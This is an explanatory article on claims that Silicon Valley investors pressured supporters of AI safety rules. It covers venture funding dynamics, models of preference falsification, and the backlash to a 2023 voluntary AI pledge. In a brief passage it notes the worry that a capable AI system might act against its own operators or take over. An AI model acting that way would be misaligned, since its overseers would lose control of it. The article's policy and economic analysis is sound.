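# Pressure on supporters of AI safety measures in Silicon Valley venture capital

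## The dispute over AI rules and the people in it

Since 2023, people in the technology industry have accused Silicon Valley investors and executives of punishing those who support modest AI safety measures. These measures are voluntary pledges, or laws requiring AI developers to test their systems, publish safety plans or report serious incidents, and they are far more limited than a ban on AI or a pause in building it. The alleged punishments range from insults on social media to lost investment. The dispute stems from a disagreement about whether AI needs rules of its own at all, which divides the investors themselves. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* described the split in December 2023 but cautioned that both camps are venture capitalists whose incentives mostly coincide, and that announcing one's values is also a way of advertising to founders.

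### Investors and developers

A venture firm raises money from institutions such as university endowments and pension funds, which are called its limited partners, and buys shares in young companies. Most of these portfolio companies return little, so the firm depends on the few that grow enormously.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is among the largest venture firms. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the 1990s browser company Netscape, started it with Ben Horowitz in 2009. The firm is openly political. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) named bad government policy as the top threat to "Little Tech", its term for startups as a political interest distinct from large technology companies. Andreessen himself has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies. General Catalyst, another big venture firm, helped establish Responsible Innovation Labs,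 the group behind a voluntary AI pledge in November 2023.

An accelerator invests earlier and in smaller amounts. It takes in groups of new startups, gives each some money and a few months of coaching in return for shares, and then presents them to investors. Y Combinator, whose chief executive is Garry Tan, is the best known. Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe went through it.

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's stated purpose is to secure AI's benefits and mitigate its risks. The company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its share sale that November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps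 News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic is the most frequent target in this dispute, but its position is not typical, because a company worth that much can easily withstand an attack that might close a startup with six months of money left.

### The case for public rules

Some people believe that advanced AI could cause catastrophes and that some public rules should bind the companies building it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Critics had complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms already happening. Time quoted the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as replying that societies can manage several risks at once, including bias, misinformation and cyberattacks.

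Supporters of AI safety laws start from the problem that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably do what its makers intend. Such a system might help someone build a weapon, disable a power grid, or act against its own operators. Developers have their own reasons to avoid disasters, so the case for a law rests on competition. A company that spends extra months on testing loses ground to one that doesn't, and much of the damage from an accident would fall on people who never dealt with the company. If every developer has to test, careful companies are no longer at a disadvantage for doing so.

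By 2026 many of the developers' own staff were making the competition argument in public. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that on 28 July employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced capabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories accept that no laboratory can slow down by itself without falling behind its competitors. Pacing is a much bigger step than a modest safety measure, and supporting a testing law does not commit anyone to it.

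People in this camp also disagree about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on open models, though its writer worries about AI takeover. It estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, which limits the threat they add. It concedes that a few safety advocates have proposed policies that open models could not survive, but describes this as a side effect of the policies, not their aim.

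### The case against them

Opponents of AI rules argue that they entrench large firms, harm open models and help China gain on the United States. Marc Andreessen made this case at length in two 2023 essays.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applied an idea from economics about who supports restrictive laws. During Prohibition, devout Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it was ruining the country, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source rivals. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers tend to win, and cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Its backers promoted it as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks then grew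 larger. This outcome is usually called regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors.

Andreessen wrote that the Baptists serve as cover for the bootleggers even when they are right, so evidence that AI is dangerous does not refute this argument. A rule that large developers dislike and small ones barely notice would count against it.

But he also denied the danger. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals of its own, and is no more going to come alive than a toaster. People who predict otherwise, he argued, offer no testable hypothesis. He also wrote that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" and that AI risk has become a "cult". These remarks about people matter to the later accusations of pressure, because a reader who accepts them has grounds to dismiss any supporter of any AI rule without looking at the rule.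 The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay line by line, also thought extinction by AI implausible, but objected that shouting "cult" does not answer whether it could happen.

Andreessen conceded more about misuse, agreeing on the a16z site that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will do harm with AI. He proposed enforcing the laws that already forbid hacking and bioweapons, using AI for defense, and banning any new bad use once someone identifies it. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win global dominance in AI. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reported that officials reacted differently once China came up. A year later the firm's founders compared early AI rules to outlawing cars because someone might someday build one that goes 500 miles an hour. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They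 Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), a hostile piece, quotes the passage at length. Whether it is reasonable to wait before adding new rules depends on how bad the first serious accident would be, and the two sides disagree most about this.

The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, appeared in October 2023 and went further. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI leads to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a six-decade campaign against technology and life. He added that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. The copy on the a16z site carries a standard notice that such posts express personal views, not the firm's. Still, anyone who took the murder claim literally would have trouble treating support for a testing law as an ordinary difference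 of opinion.

Replying to Andreessen's manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked who was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. Gary Marcus, a founder of two AI companies, wrote in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that an optimist can work on the risks without casting people as the enemy for seeing those risks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

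More recent versions of this outlook are narrower and easier to defend. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, runs the venture firm 8VC and owns shares in Anthropic. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reported his warning in September 2026 that the rules OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing could produce an "oligopoly" in control of policy. He also said that safety "is a real thing" and that he was proud of his investment. Because he was criticizing a company whose success enriches him, self-interest explains his view less easily than it explains most. Self-interested positions are more common, and Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* acknowledges this in defending an open letter for open-weight models that companies signed in July 2026. It says that every signatory gains from competition among model makers, and that signing was a selfish act that also happened to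 suit consumers.

Much of the dispute is over whether a law can regulate the largest AI companies without affecting everyone else. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was meant to do this by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Opponents argued that officials could change the threshold later and that developers might be held responsible for what customers did with a modified model (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

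### Two labels

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that emerged around 2010 among philosophers and donors who wanted to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Some of them concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was one of the top priorities, and foundations with ties to the movement now fund a good deal of AI safety work. The movement's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive and one of its largest donors, turned out to be a fraud.

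Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online as a counter-movement to effective altruism, whose name it mocks. Its adherents want technology to develop as fast as possible and call their opponents Luddites. In his manifesto, Andreessen professes "accelerationism" and lists @BasedBeffJezos, a pseudonymous e/acc account, first among its patron saints.

In arguments over AI rules, people use both terms more often to accuse than to describe. When someone posted a list of EA-affiliated groups backing SB 1047, Tan replied "EA just doing EA things", Goldman reported. The reply dismissed the groups without addressing the bill. The labels are also a poor guide to people's positions. In June 2024 Amodei, whose company has a reputation for caution, said that the regulation in SB 1047 came too early.

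### Four degrees of pressure

People who face this pressure tend to describe everything from a rude post to a canceled investment as retaliation. The four forms below differ in how they harm the target and in the evidence needed to prove them. All the examples are invented.

| Form | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | An attack on a position or on the person who holds it | An investor posts that a startup's support for a testing law is naive. |
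| Boycott call | A public appeal to refuse money from, sell to, buy from or work with a firm because of its position | The investor urges all founders to stop buying the startup's software. |
| Funding threat | A statement or hint that investment will be refused or withdrawn because of a position | Over coffee, a partner at a venture firm tells the founder that people who sign such letters find their next round difficult. |
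| Carried-out penalty | A documented loss of money, work, customers or access that followed from a position | The partner withdraws an agreed investment, and an email gives the letter as the reason. |

Most founders and investors who describe private pressure do so anonymously, and anonymity affects some of the four forms of pressure more than others. Criticism and boycott calls are public, so anyone can read and judge them. A funding threat is usually made in conversation, so the only evidence may be one person's memory of a hint, which the speaker may have meant as friendly advice.

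It is even harder to establish that a penalty was carried out, because venture firms turn down nearly every startup they see and seldom explain why. A founder who backed a safety bill may then fail to raise money, but so do many founders who said nothing. Showing a penalty therefore requires evidence that links the loss to the founder's position, such as a message, a witness, or a sudden reversal of a decision already made. Anonymous accounts generally omit these details because they would identify the speaker. Fear of retaliation is a good reason to withhold a name, so anonymity does not discredit a story, but it does make it impossible to tell whether three stories describe three incidents or the same one.

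Two other kinds of pressure are separate from this scale. Election spending threatens politicians' seats, not founders' funding. Governments can also impose penalties, as the Pentagon did on Anthropic in 2026, but that is not evidence that any investor did the same.

### Chronology, November 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: Responsible Innovation Labs publishes its voluntary AI pledge, and Andreessen responds "Absolutely not", as Axios reported.
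- December 2023: Andreessen Horowitz announces donations to members of Congress on the single issue of technology.
- June to September 2024: Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator oppose SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes.
- July 2024: Andreessen and Horowitz publish their "Little Tech" program and endorse Donald Trump.
- August 2025: Andreessen Horowitz helps launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates.
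- October 2025: David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and safety nonprofits object to subpoenas from OpenAI.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, for which Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, gives the firm's lobbying much of the credit.
- Early 2026: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refuses two military uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.
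- 12 June 2026: Anthropic switches off its newest models after the Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from them, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- July 2026: Technology companies sign a letter for open-weight models without Anthropic, which publishes its own position three days later, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
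- September 2026: Lonsdale criticizes the regulatory campaigns of OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 20 November 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces that it has closed its public offering at $83 a share.

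## Why founders and investors may stay silent without being threatened

A startup needs its investors' help long after their first investment, so a founder has reasons not to annoy them even if nobody has threatened her. Investors find many of their deals through each other, so they have similar reasons to be careful. Silence among founders is therefore weak evidence of threats. It may not even be a sign of caution, because many founders could agree with their investors about AI laws.

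### After the first investment

Most young startups spend more than they earn. When the money from the first investment, or seed round, runs low, the company has to sell more shares in a follow-on round. Investors usually call the first follow-on round a Series A. *Who You Know Matters* (Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu, 2004) traced 16,315 companies that US venture funds first backed between 1980 and 1999. About a third got no further than their first round, and the median company raised money twice.

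A company's existing investors affect its chances of raising more money. They often sit on its board, which can replace the chief executive. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and Kaplan (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists and found them unwilling to bargain much over board control or their right to keep buying shares in later rounds. The paper also cites earlier research in which only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive when they went public.

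Investors also provide useful contacts. In the same survey, 72% said they connected their companies with other investors, 69% with customers, and 46% said they helped them hire employees. These figures may be inflated because venture capitalists were reporting on their own usefulness. The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), made the same claim for its members, mentioning board seats, advice and contacts, in a letter asking Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047.

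An investor can withdraw most of this help without breaking a promise, since nobody has a contractual right to a warm introduction. The average venture firm in the survey called ten references before a deal, and a founder will rarely learn that one of them sounded unenthusiastic, let alone why.

But an existing investor can do the most damage by declining to invest again. Gil, in *VC Signaling Coming Home To Roost*, explained that other firms see the seed investor's name in an article about the startup and call to ask whether it is buying more shares. If it isn't, they assume that the investor who knows the company best has found something wrong with it. The refusal does more harm when the investor is famous or put in a lot of money the first time. According to Gil, perhaps 1% of startups are growing so fast that they can ignore the signal, and failing startups will close anyway. Most are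 in between, and one bad sign can stop their funding round. Feld (2010), in *Entrepreneurs dislike signaling vcs dislike free riders*, added that the bad signal remains even if the investor sells its shares back.

CB Insights, a research company, tried to measure the effect using seed rounds from 2008 to mid-2013. Overall, 35% of startups with venture money in their seed round later raised a Series A, compared with 51% of those with a seed investor from a list of 18 prominent firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. The figure was 27% when the prominent investor did not take part in the next round. Part of that drop must come from investors correctly avoiding weak companies, so the signal itself does less harm than the figures suggest. Investor Chris Dixon's much-repeated warning that a startup in this position is "probably dead" also looks exaggerated given these figures. Dixon then worked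 for a small seed fund that competed with the big firms, and he later joined Andreessen Horowitz.

Refusals of this kind are also very common. Gil gave the example of a fund that makes 30 seed investments a year but leads only 10 Series A rounds, so at least two-thirds of its startups get no second investment from it. Even the founder may therefore be unable to tell whether her politics affected the decision.

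### What investors need from each other and from founders

Venture firms often invest in a company together, which they call syndication. This spreads the risk and gives each firm a second opinion. A firm that invites others into a promising deal also expects to be invited into one of theirs later. In *Who You Know Matters*, Hochberg and colleagues used records of 47,705 investment rounds to map which of 1,974 firms had invested together. Half of the companies had more than one venture investor. Yet the average firm had shared deals with only about 4% of the other firms active over the previous five years, so most firms kept going back to the same few partners.

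About 67% of startups survived their first round, either by raising more money or by reaching a sale or stock-market listing, compared with 72% when the lead investor was one standard deviation better connected than average. The researchers controlled for the investor's experience and measured its connections before the results came in, which makes it less likely that success simply attracted partners. Falling out with its usual partners could therefore hurt both a firm and its startups.

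Venture firms sometimes exclude each other from deals. In *Networking as a Barrier to Entry*, Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu (2009) studied what happened to a local firm after it did business with an outsider who might enter its home market. In state markets with five or fewer established firms, its chance of being invited into another local firm's deal fell by 1.1 percentage points the next year, from an average of 4.8%. The effect grew over the following five years. Local firms seem to have gained from keeping outsiders away, because where they were one standard deviation more closely connected, startups sold their shares at valuations about 10% lower. The researchers could not rule out other reasons for the low prices, and valuations were disclosed for only a fifth of the funding rounds in their database.

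This is hard to apply directly to the dispute over AI. In the study, the offense was helping a competitor, and the punishment fell on investors, not founders. It was also concentrated in small markets, where a few firms can easily act together, and Silicon Valley has far more than five venture firms. The study does show that investors can exclude others for years without announcing it publicly.

The researchers also noticed a problem with their test that applies equally to political speech. A firm will only deal with an outsider if it expects the others to be fairly lenient, so the cases researchers can observe are the mild ones. Founders who speak up for AI laws probably also expect to get away with it. If nothing happens to them, that is weak evidence of what would have happened to the founders who kept quiet.

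Investors need founders too. Venture capitalists in the survey by Gompers and colleagues made 1.7 formal offers for every deal they closed, partly because founders with several offers can turn some down. Existing portfolio companies referred 8% of their deals, and another 31% came through professional networks, in which founders talk to each other. A firm known for punishing people over their opinions could miss a chance to invest in a very successful company. Successful founders can also snub their current investors. Fortune's *The other seed signaling problem* (2012) described cases where the founder of a startup that was plainly doing well went around its existing investors to raise money elsewhere, which embarrasses a venture firm much as a refusal embarrasses a startup.

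Founders and investors can each put pressure on the other, depending on who needs whom. A founder with four months of money left and a single interested investor will probably be more careful about what she says on AI laws than one with five offers, who can say what she likes.

### What speaking up might cost

Suppose a founder needs to raise a Series A and knows twelve firms that might lead it, putting in the most money and negotiating the terms. Each has a 15% chance of saying yes, and each decides independently. The chance that all twelve refuse is 0.85¹², or 14%. If she signs a public letter supporting a testing law and four of the firms rule her out because of it, the chance that the other eight all refuse is 0.85⁸, or 27%.

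In practice she can't know in advance whether the four would retaliate. If she puts a 25% chance on all four doing so, her risk of raising nothing is

0.75 × 14.2% + 0.25 × 27.2% ≈ 17.5%.

Signing would add one more name to the letter, but it also adds about three percentage points to the risk that her company runs out of money. She could support the law, think retaliation unlikely, and still reasonably decide not to sign.

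She could arrive at that 25% without anyone threatening her. Andreessen and Horowitz have publicly called American technology supremacy, and the part startups play in it, "a first class political issue on par with any other". She may wonder whether they would refuse to fund a founder who disagreed with them, though their statement doesn't mean that they would. If she then saw an investor insult another founder online for supporting the law, she might raise her estimate to 50%, even if the investor never intended to refuse anyone money. That would put her risk at 21%.

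The calculation changes if investors copy one another. Suppose the remaining eight firms hear about the four refusals and conclude that something is wrong with the business, so each now has only a 10% chance of saying yes. The chance that all eight refuse is then 0.9⁸, or 43%. With the founder's original 25% estimate of retaliation, her overall risk rises from 17.5% to 21%. This can happen even if the eight firms have no opinion about AI laws and don't know that the first four had one.

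Investors can also make similar decisions without copying one another, because they look at the same sales figures. If half of all startups look strong, with a 25% chance of funding at each firm, and half look weak, with a 5% chance, the average is still 15%, but the risk that all twelve firms refuse rises to 29%. Losing four firms raises it to 38%, an increase of 10 points instead of the original 13. Shared opinions therefore make fundraising riskier overall, but retaliation by a few firms matters slightly less, since strong startups will find money anyway and weak ones probably won't.

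It is reasonable for investors to watch each other. Walker, in *Who Else Is Investing Is a Legitimate VC Question*, argued that a small investor has good reason to ask whether the lead investor knows the industry and will be able to invest again. Copying can also help a founder, because a respected firm's investment may bring in several others. Gil pointed out that most firms don't know who else has turned a startup down. They do usually know who its existing investors are, so a founder has most reason to worry about offending those investors.

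### Private opinions and public ones

The economist Timur Kuran gave the name "preference falsification" to saying in public something other than what one believes, because the truth would be costly to say. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, defined a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot. In Kuran's model, people weigh two things when they choose what to say in public:

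V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here *x* is what the person privately wants and *y* is what they say they want. *R* is the benefit to their reputation, which grows as more people publicly take the same position. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as *y* moves further from *x*. The model leaves out whether the person's side wins, because one person's statement has almost no effect on that.

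A founder who privately favors a testing law will publicly go along with her investors as long as the damage to her reputation from disagreeing would outweigh her discomfort at pretending to agree. The founders who care most speak first, and the damage from speaking shrinks as more founders publicly support the law.

Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and he fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted it would succeed. Kuran's later article on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never*, argued that people who hid their dislike of their governments had "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of an uprising. Founders who keep quiet about AI laws might likewise each conclude that they are alone in their views.

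The comparison has limits. Losing an investor is far less serious than facing a dictator's secret police. Kuran's model also has two political camps, and people who support neither get no benefit to their reputation, but a founder can usually say nothing about AI laws without suffering any harm. Strictly speaking, silence isn't preference falsification either. The term would fit someone who signed the Y Combinator founders' letter against SB 1047 while privately hoping the bill would pass.

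A group's behavior can reveal little about its members' opinions, as a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. The original example was a riot, but the model also applies to founders deciding whether to support a law. If 100 founders have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the founder with threshold 0 speaks up without waiting for anyone. The founder with threshold 1 follows, then the founder with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have spoken.

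If the founder with threshold 1 leaves the group, only the first founder speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak first. Granovetter got the same result by replacing the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. This raises the group's average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference too small for an opinion poll to detect.

Granovetter also gave a general rule. If *r* is the share of people who have acted so far, and *F(r)* is the share whose threshold is *r* or lower, then *F(r)* is also the share who will have acted at the next step. The process stops when *F(r) = r*. In the second group, this happens as soon as 1% have spoken, because only that same 1% have a threshold of 1% or lower.

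Granovetter wrote that a newspaper would report the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker. A reporter covering the founders might likewise describe either an industry that wants regulation or one eccentric who does, and both stories would be wrong about what most of the people involved think. A letter signed by hundreds of founders is just as easy to misread, since many of them may have signed only because the others did.

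This also means that someone who wanted to keep a whole industry quiet wouldn't have to frighten everyone in it. Deterring the people who would speak second or third might be enough. Real founders don't have exact thresholds, though, and they see only some of what others say. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* presents a computer model of Kuran's theory in which people's knowledge of each other's views varies, and it reproduces a pattern in which sudden mass changes of this kind are sweeping but rare. A majority could therefore stay hidden for a very long time.

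### Agreement or fear

Quiet founders may privately agree with their investors, although the explanations above assume that they disagree. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed 691 founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017 for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). Most were Democrats, and 83% supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year. But their views on regulation resembled those of Republican donors. About 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis.

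Computer science students at Stanford already held many of the same views, while biology students did not. Undergraduates have no investors to please, so this is good evidence that much of the industry's dislike of regulation is sincere. Starting a company may strengthen that dislike. Malhotra has also found, using surveys from several countries among other data, that running a small business makes people's views on regulation more conservative. Founders and investors could therefore come to agree without either putting pressure on the other.

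But the survey came years before the fight over AI safety laws, and only 16% of the people contacted replied. Someone who thinks firing workers should be easier might still want OpenAI to publish a safety plan. Founders can also favor a law and do nothing for reasons unrelated to fear. A founder busy with a product may hope that someone else will call the senator's office. In their review of why people fail to act together, Macy and Evtushenko list the temptation to let others do the work and the fear of disapproval as separate explanations.

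A secret poll could help separate these explanations. If 40% of founders supported a testing law anonymously and 5% did so in public, something would be keeping the rest quiet. If the anonymous figure were also about 5%, there would be little hidden support to explain. Founders who don't trust a pollster's promise of secrecy could answer a list experiment instead. The pollster gives half of them four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I support the testing law", and asks only how many they agree with. If the average is 1.8 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, about 40% support the law, and nobody has had to say so.

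Such a gap would still not show that investors are the cause, because founders may also worry about customers or co-founders, or simply have other priorities. The evidence would be stronger if the gap were wider among founders whose investors openly oppose AI laws, or among those about to raise money. Without polls like these, legislators have only founders' public statements. Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification* notes that such statements may be a poor guide to what people think.

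If founders regularly came out for AI laws soon after selling their companies, when they no longer depended on investors, that would suggest they had been holding back. The same applies to investors who leave a venture firm, such as John O'Farrell, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, although departing partners often keep a share of the profits from older funds, so they may still have money at stake. But people could also speak up after leaving because they have changed their minds or have more time for politics. A fairer test would be whether founders who have sold their companies speak up more than those still raising money, and whether the difference is larger for AI laws than for subjects their investors don't care about.

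## The 2023 responsible AI pledge and the reaction to its signatories

In November 2023, founders, engineers and rival investors criticized about 35 investors online for signing a voluntary pledge on responsible AI. One chief executive called the signatories a helpful list of firms to refuse money from. Most of the alleged pressure in this dispute comes from investors and falls on founders, but in this case investors were the targets.

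### What the signatories promised

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) is a nonprofit that advises startups and their investors. Hemant Taneja, the chief executive of General Catalyst, founded it with two former executives of the payments company Stripe (Fortune, 2023). Its early work had little to do with AI. Its 2022 newsletter archive includes a report on carbon accounting, a memo on reproductive health care and an open letter about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

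In 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs began writing AI standards for startups. Lauren Wagner, one of its advisers, told Fortune that big companies already had trust and safety teams and people with doctorates in the subject, while early-stage companies had neither. *Overview*, a planning paper from the group, described the future protocol as a "practical decision guide and accountability mechanism" for startups and their investors.

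The draft that circulated that September asked venture firms to consider the commitments during due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying shares, and to encourage their portfolio companies to do the same, according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023). A startup that was careless about AI risks might therefore have found it harder to raise money. This differs from a threat to withhold funding over what a founder said about AI laws, because it concerned how the company built its product.

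Fortune reported in October that dozens of firms had signed the pledge, but that some had asked not to be named. The public backlash came a month later, so those firms were not reacting to it. They may have expected trouble or just been waiting for their partners to approve.

RIL published the final version in San Francisco on 14 November, alongside Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary and a former venture capitalist. Her department had given feedback on the text. Raimondo said that voluntary commitments could not come only from the biggest AI companies, several of which had already made some at the White House, according to Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing*. The signatories made five commitments:

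1. Commit to responsible AI in general, and set up some internal process for governing it.
2. Provide "appropriate" transparency and documentation.
3. Forecast a product's risks as well as its benefits.
4. Audit and test products to ensure that they are safe.
5. Collect feedback and keep making improvements.

A 15-page protocol accompanied the list. It gave step-by-step instructions for each commitment and pointed readers to other resources, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

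The pledge was very weak, even compared with other modest safety measures. Government Technology noted that its principles were general and came with "no clear enforcement mechanism". Each company could decide how much transparency was appropriate, and a signatory that did nothing risked only embarrassment. Gaurab Bansal, RIL's executive director, told Axios that the aim was to encourage "a mindset of responsibility" among people building companies.

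Axios reported that 35 investors signed the pledge, while Taneja's announcement claimed more than 35 venture firms and about 15 other companies. The signatories included Bain Capital Ventures, Insight Partners, IVP, Lux Capital, Mayfield and SoftBank's investment arm, as well as the AI developer Inflection. The Ford Foundation also signed, and had given RIL a grant for its core costs, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks nonprofits. As a grantmaker, the foundation has little to lose if founders refuse investment.

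### "A list to not accept money from"

Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto had come out the month before, reposted the announcement and wrote "Absolutely not." Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that he liked Taneja and many of the signatories but rejected their "philosophy of capitulation". "We will fight government control over compute with everything we have," he added, referring to the computing power that AI needs. Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur, read the post aloud in *AI Discourse Deranged*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the reaction. Neither Andreessen nor Srinivasan asked anyone in these posts to avoid the firms.

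Other people did talk about avoiding the signatories. PYMNTS (2023), a trade publication on payments and technology, quoted the chief executive of a Web3 company (one that builds internet services on blockchains), who had written, "Thanks, very helpful list to not accept money from." *Responsible Innovation Lab*, an item in the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, described the signatories as "getting roasted left and right" and mentioned talk on X that a list of investors to avoid had "dropped".

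The Web3 executive's post comes close to a boycott call, since calling the list helpful implies that other founders should use it too, but it literally states only what one person intended to do. Neither publication named anyone who had posted such a remark, and both may have been referring to the same post. PYMNTS also did not report whether any of the signatories had wanted to invest in the executive's company, so the executive may not have been turning down an actual offer.

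More seriously, PYMNTS also reported that some people in AI had canceled scheduled meetings with venture capitalists because they believed statements like the pledge endangered open-source research and helped large companies capture regulation. If so, the signatories were actually penalized, because they lost access to founders they had arranged to meet. But PYMNTS gave the claim only part of one sentence and did not identify the founders or firms, or give a number. It put the reason for canceling in quotation marks, which suggests that it was relying on something a founder had written, perhaps in a single post.

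These reports describe individuals who were annoyed and in some cases may have acted on it. They do not mention an organizer, a petition or a group of founders who agreed to refuse the signatories' money, so they are not good evidence of an organized boycott. They also do not mention any signatory withdrawing from the pledge.

### Whether a pledge leads to a law

Critics of the pledge mostly worried about what might follow it. On the podcast, Labenz's co-host Erik Torenberg, an investor who later joined Andreessen Horowitz, called it a possible "Trojan horse". If respected investors agree that AI companies need standards, he argued, then whoever writes the standards gains moral authority, and a government can later turn that authority into a legal power to decide who may build AI. He thought social media companies had already made this mistake by being apologetic and reasonable with their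 critics, and had ended up with less control over their own platforms. He said this was why people in the industry didn't want to concede "even an inch".

Torenberg also mentioned a comparison Andreessen likes to make to an imagined early internet in which people had to register with a governing body before starting a website. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar point about databases.

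Labenz answered that no such body had ever existed and that the critics had imagined it. The main federal rule at the time came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. As Labenz described it, developers had to tell the government if they were training a model with about ten times the computing power used for GPT-4, which might affect five or ten companies. He also rejected the comparison with databases, because a database is inert, while AI systems were beginning to plan and use tools. He thought the critics were more likely than the signatories to bring about strict laws. Polls showed that voters of both parties wanted the government to act on AI, and an industry that attacked its own members for publishing best practices would give legislators little reason to wait.

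Labenz had not signed the pledge and generally avoids signing such statements. His company, Waymark, uses a language model to write scripts for video advertisements, so he had reason to dislike burdensome rules. He still thought the five commitments were "basically just common sense" for anyone selling software.

Labenz suggested that a voluntary pledge could have legal force without a new law. Under US product liability law, a manufacturer can be expected to take the care reasonable for experts in making similar products. If a court accepted RIL's protocol as a description of what careful AI companies do, a harmed customer could use it against a company that had never signed. Labenz took his summary of the law from an AI search engine, and he was only guessing that this worried the critics. But US courts do consider an industry's customs when deciding whether a company was negligent, so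 a startup would have had some reason to care about a pledge that other companies made.

The critics were right that the organizers wanted the standards to spread. Bansal told Axios that he hoped for a "movement" of investors and operators, and that RIL was spending more time on Capitol Hill. Lowenstein Sandler (2024) told its clients that signatories could improve safety by pushing other companies to adopt similar rules.

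Taneja's stated purpose, however, was to prevent bad laws. He wrote in his announcement that Silicon Valley had generally denounced Biden's order, although it consisted largely of reporting requirements. He agreed that the order could turn into regulation that slowed innovation and made American companies uncompetitive, but thought working with Washington was the best way to avoid this. Srinivasan and Taneja feared the same outcome but disagreed about whether cooperation made it more likely.

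### Whether investors should set standards for founders

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group Fast.ai, objected to the fourth commitment. "It is literally impossible to *ensure* safety of a general purpose model," he wrote, and he thought trying would probably make things less safe. His objection is strongest for models that anyone can download and modify, because the developer can't test for uses that other people have yet to invent, and weaker for single-purpose products. Labenz said the worst Waymark's model could do was write a hostile or racist script, which his company could test for, and he didn't think Waymark should have to meet the same standard as a frontier developer. Taneja's announcement listed the fourth commitment simply as "auditing and testing", which a company can do without guaranteeing safety.

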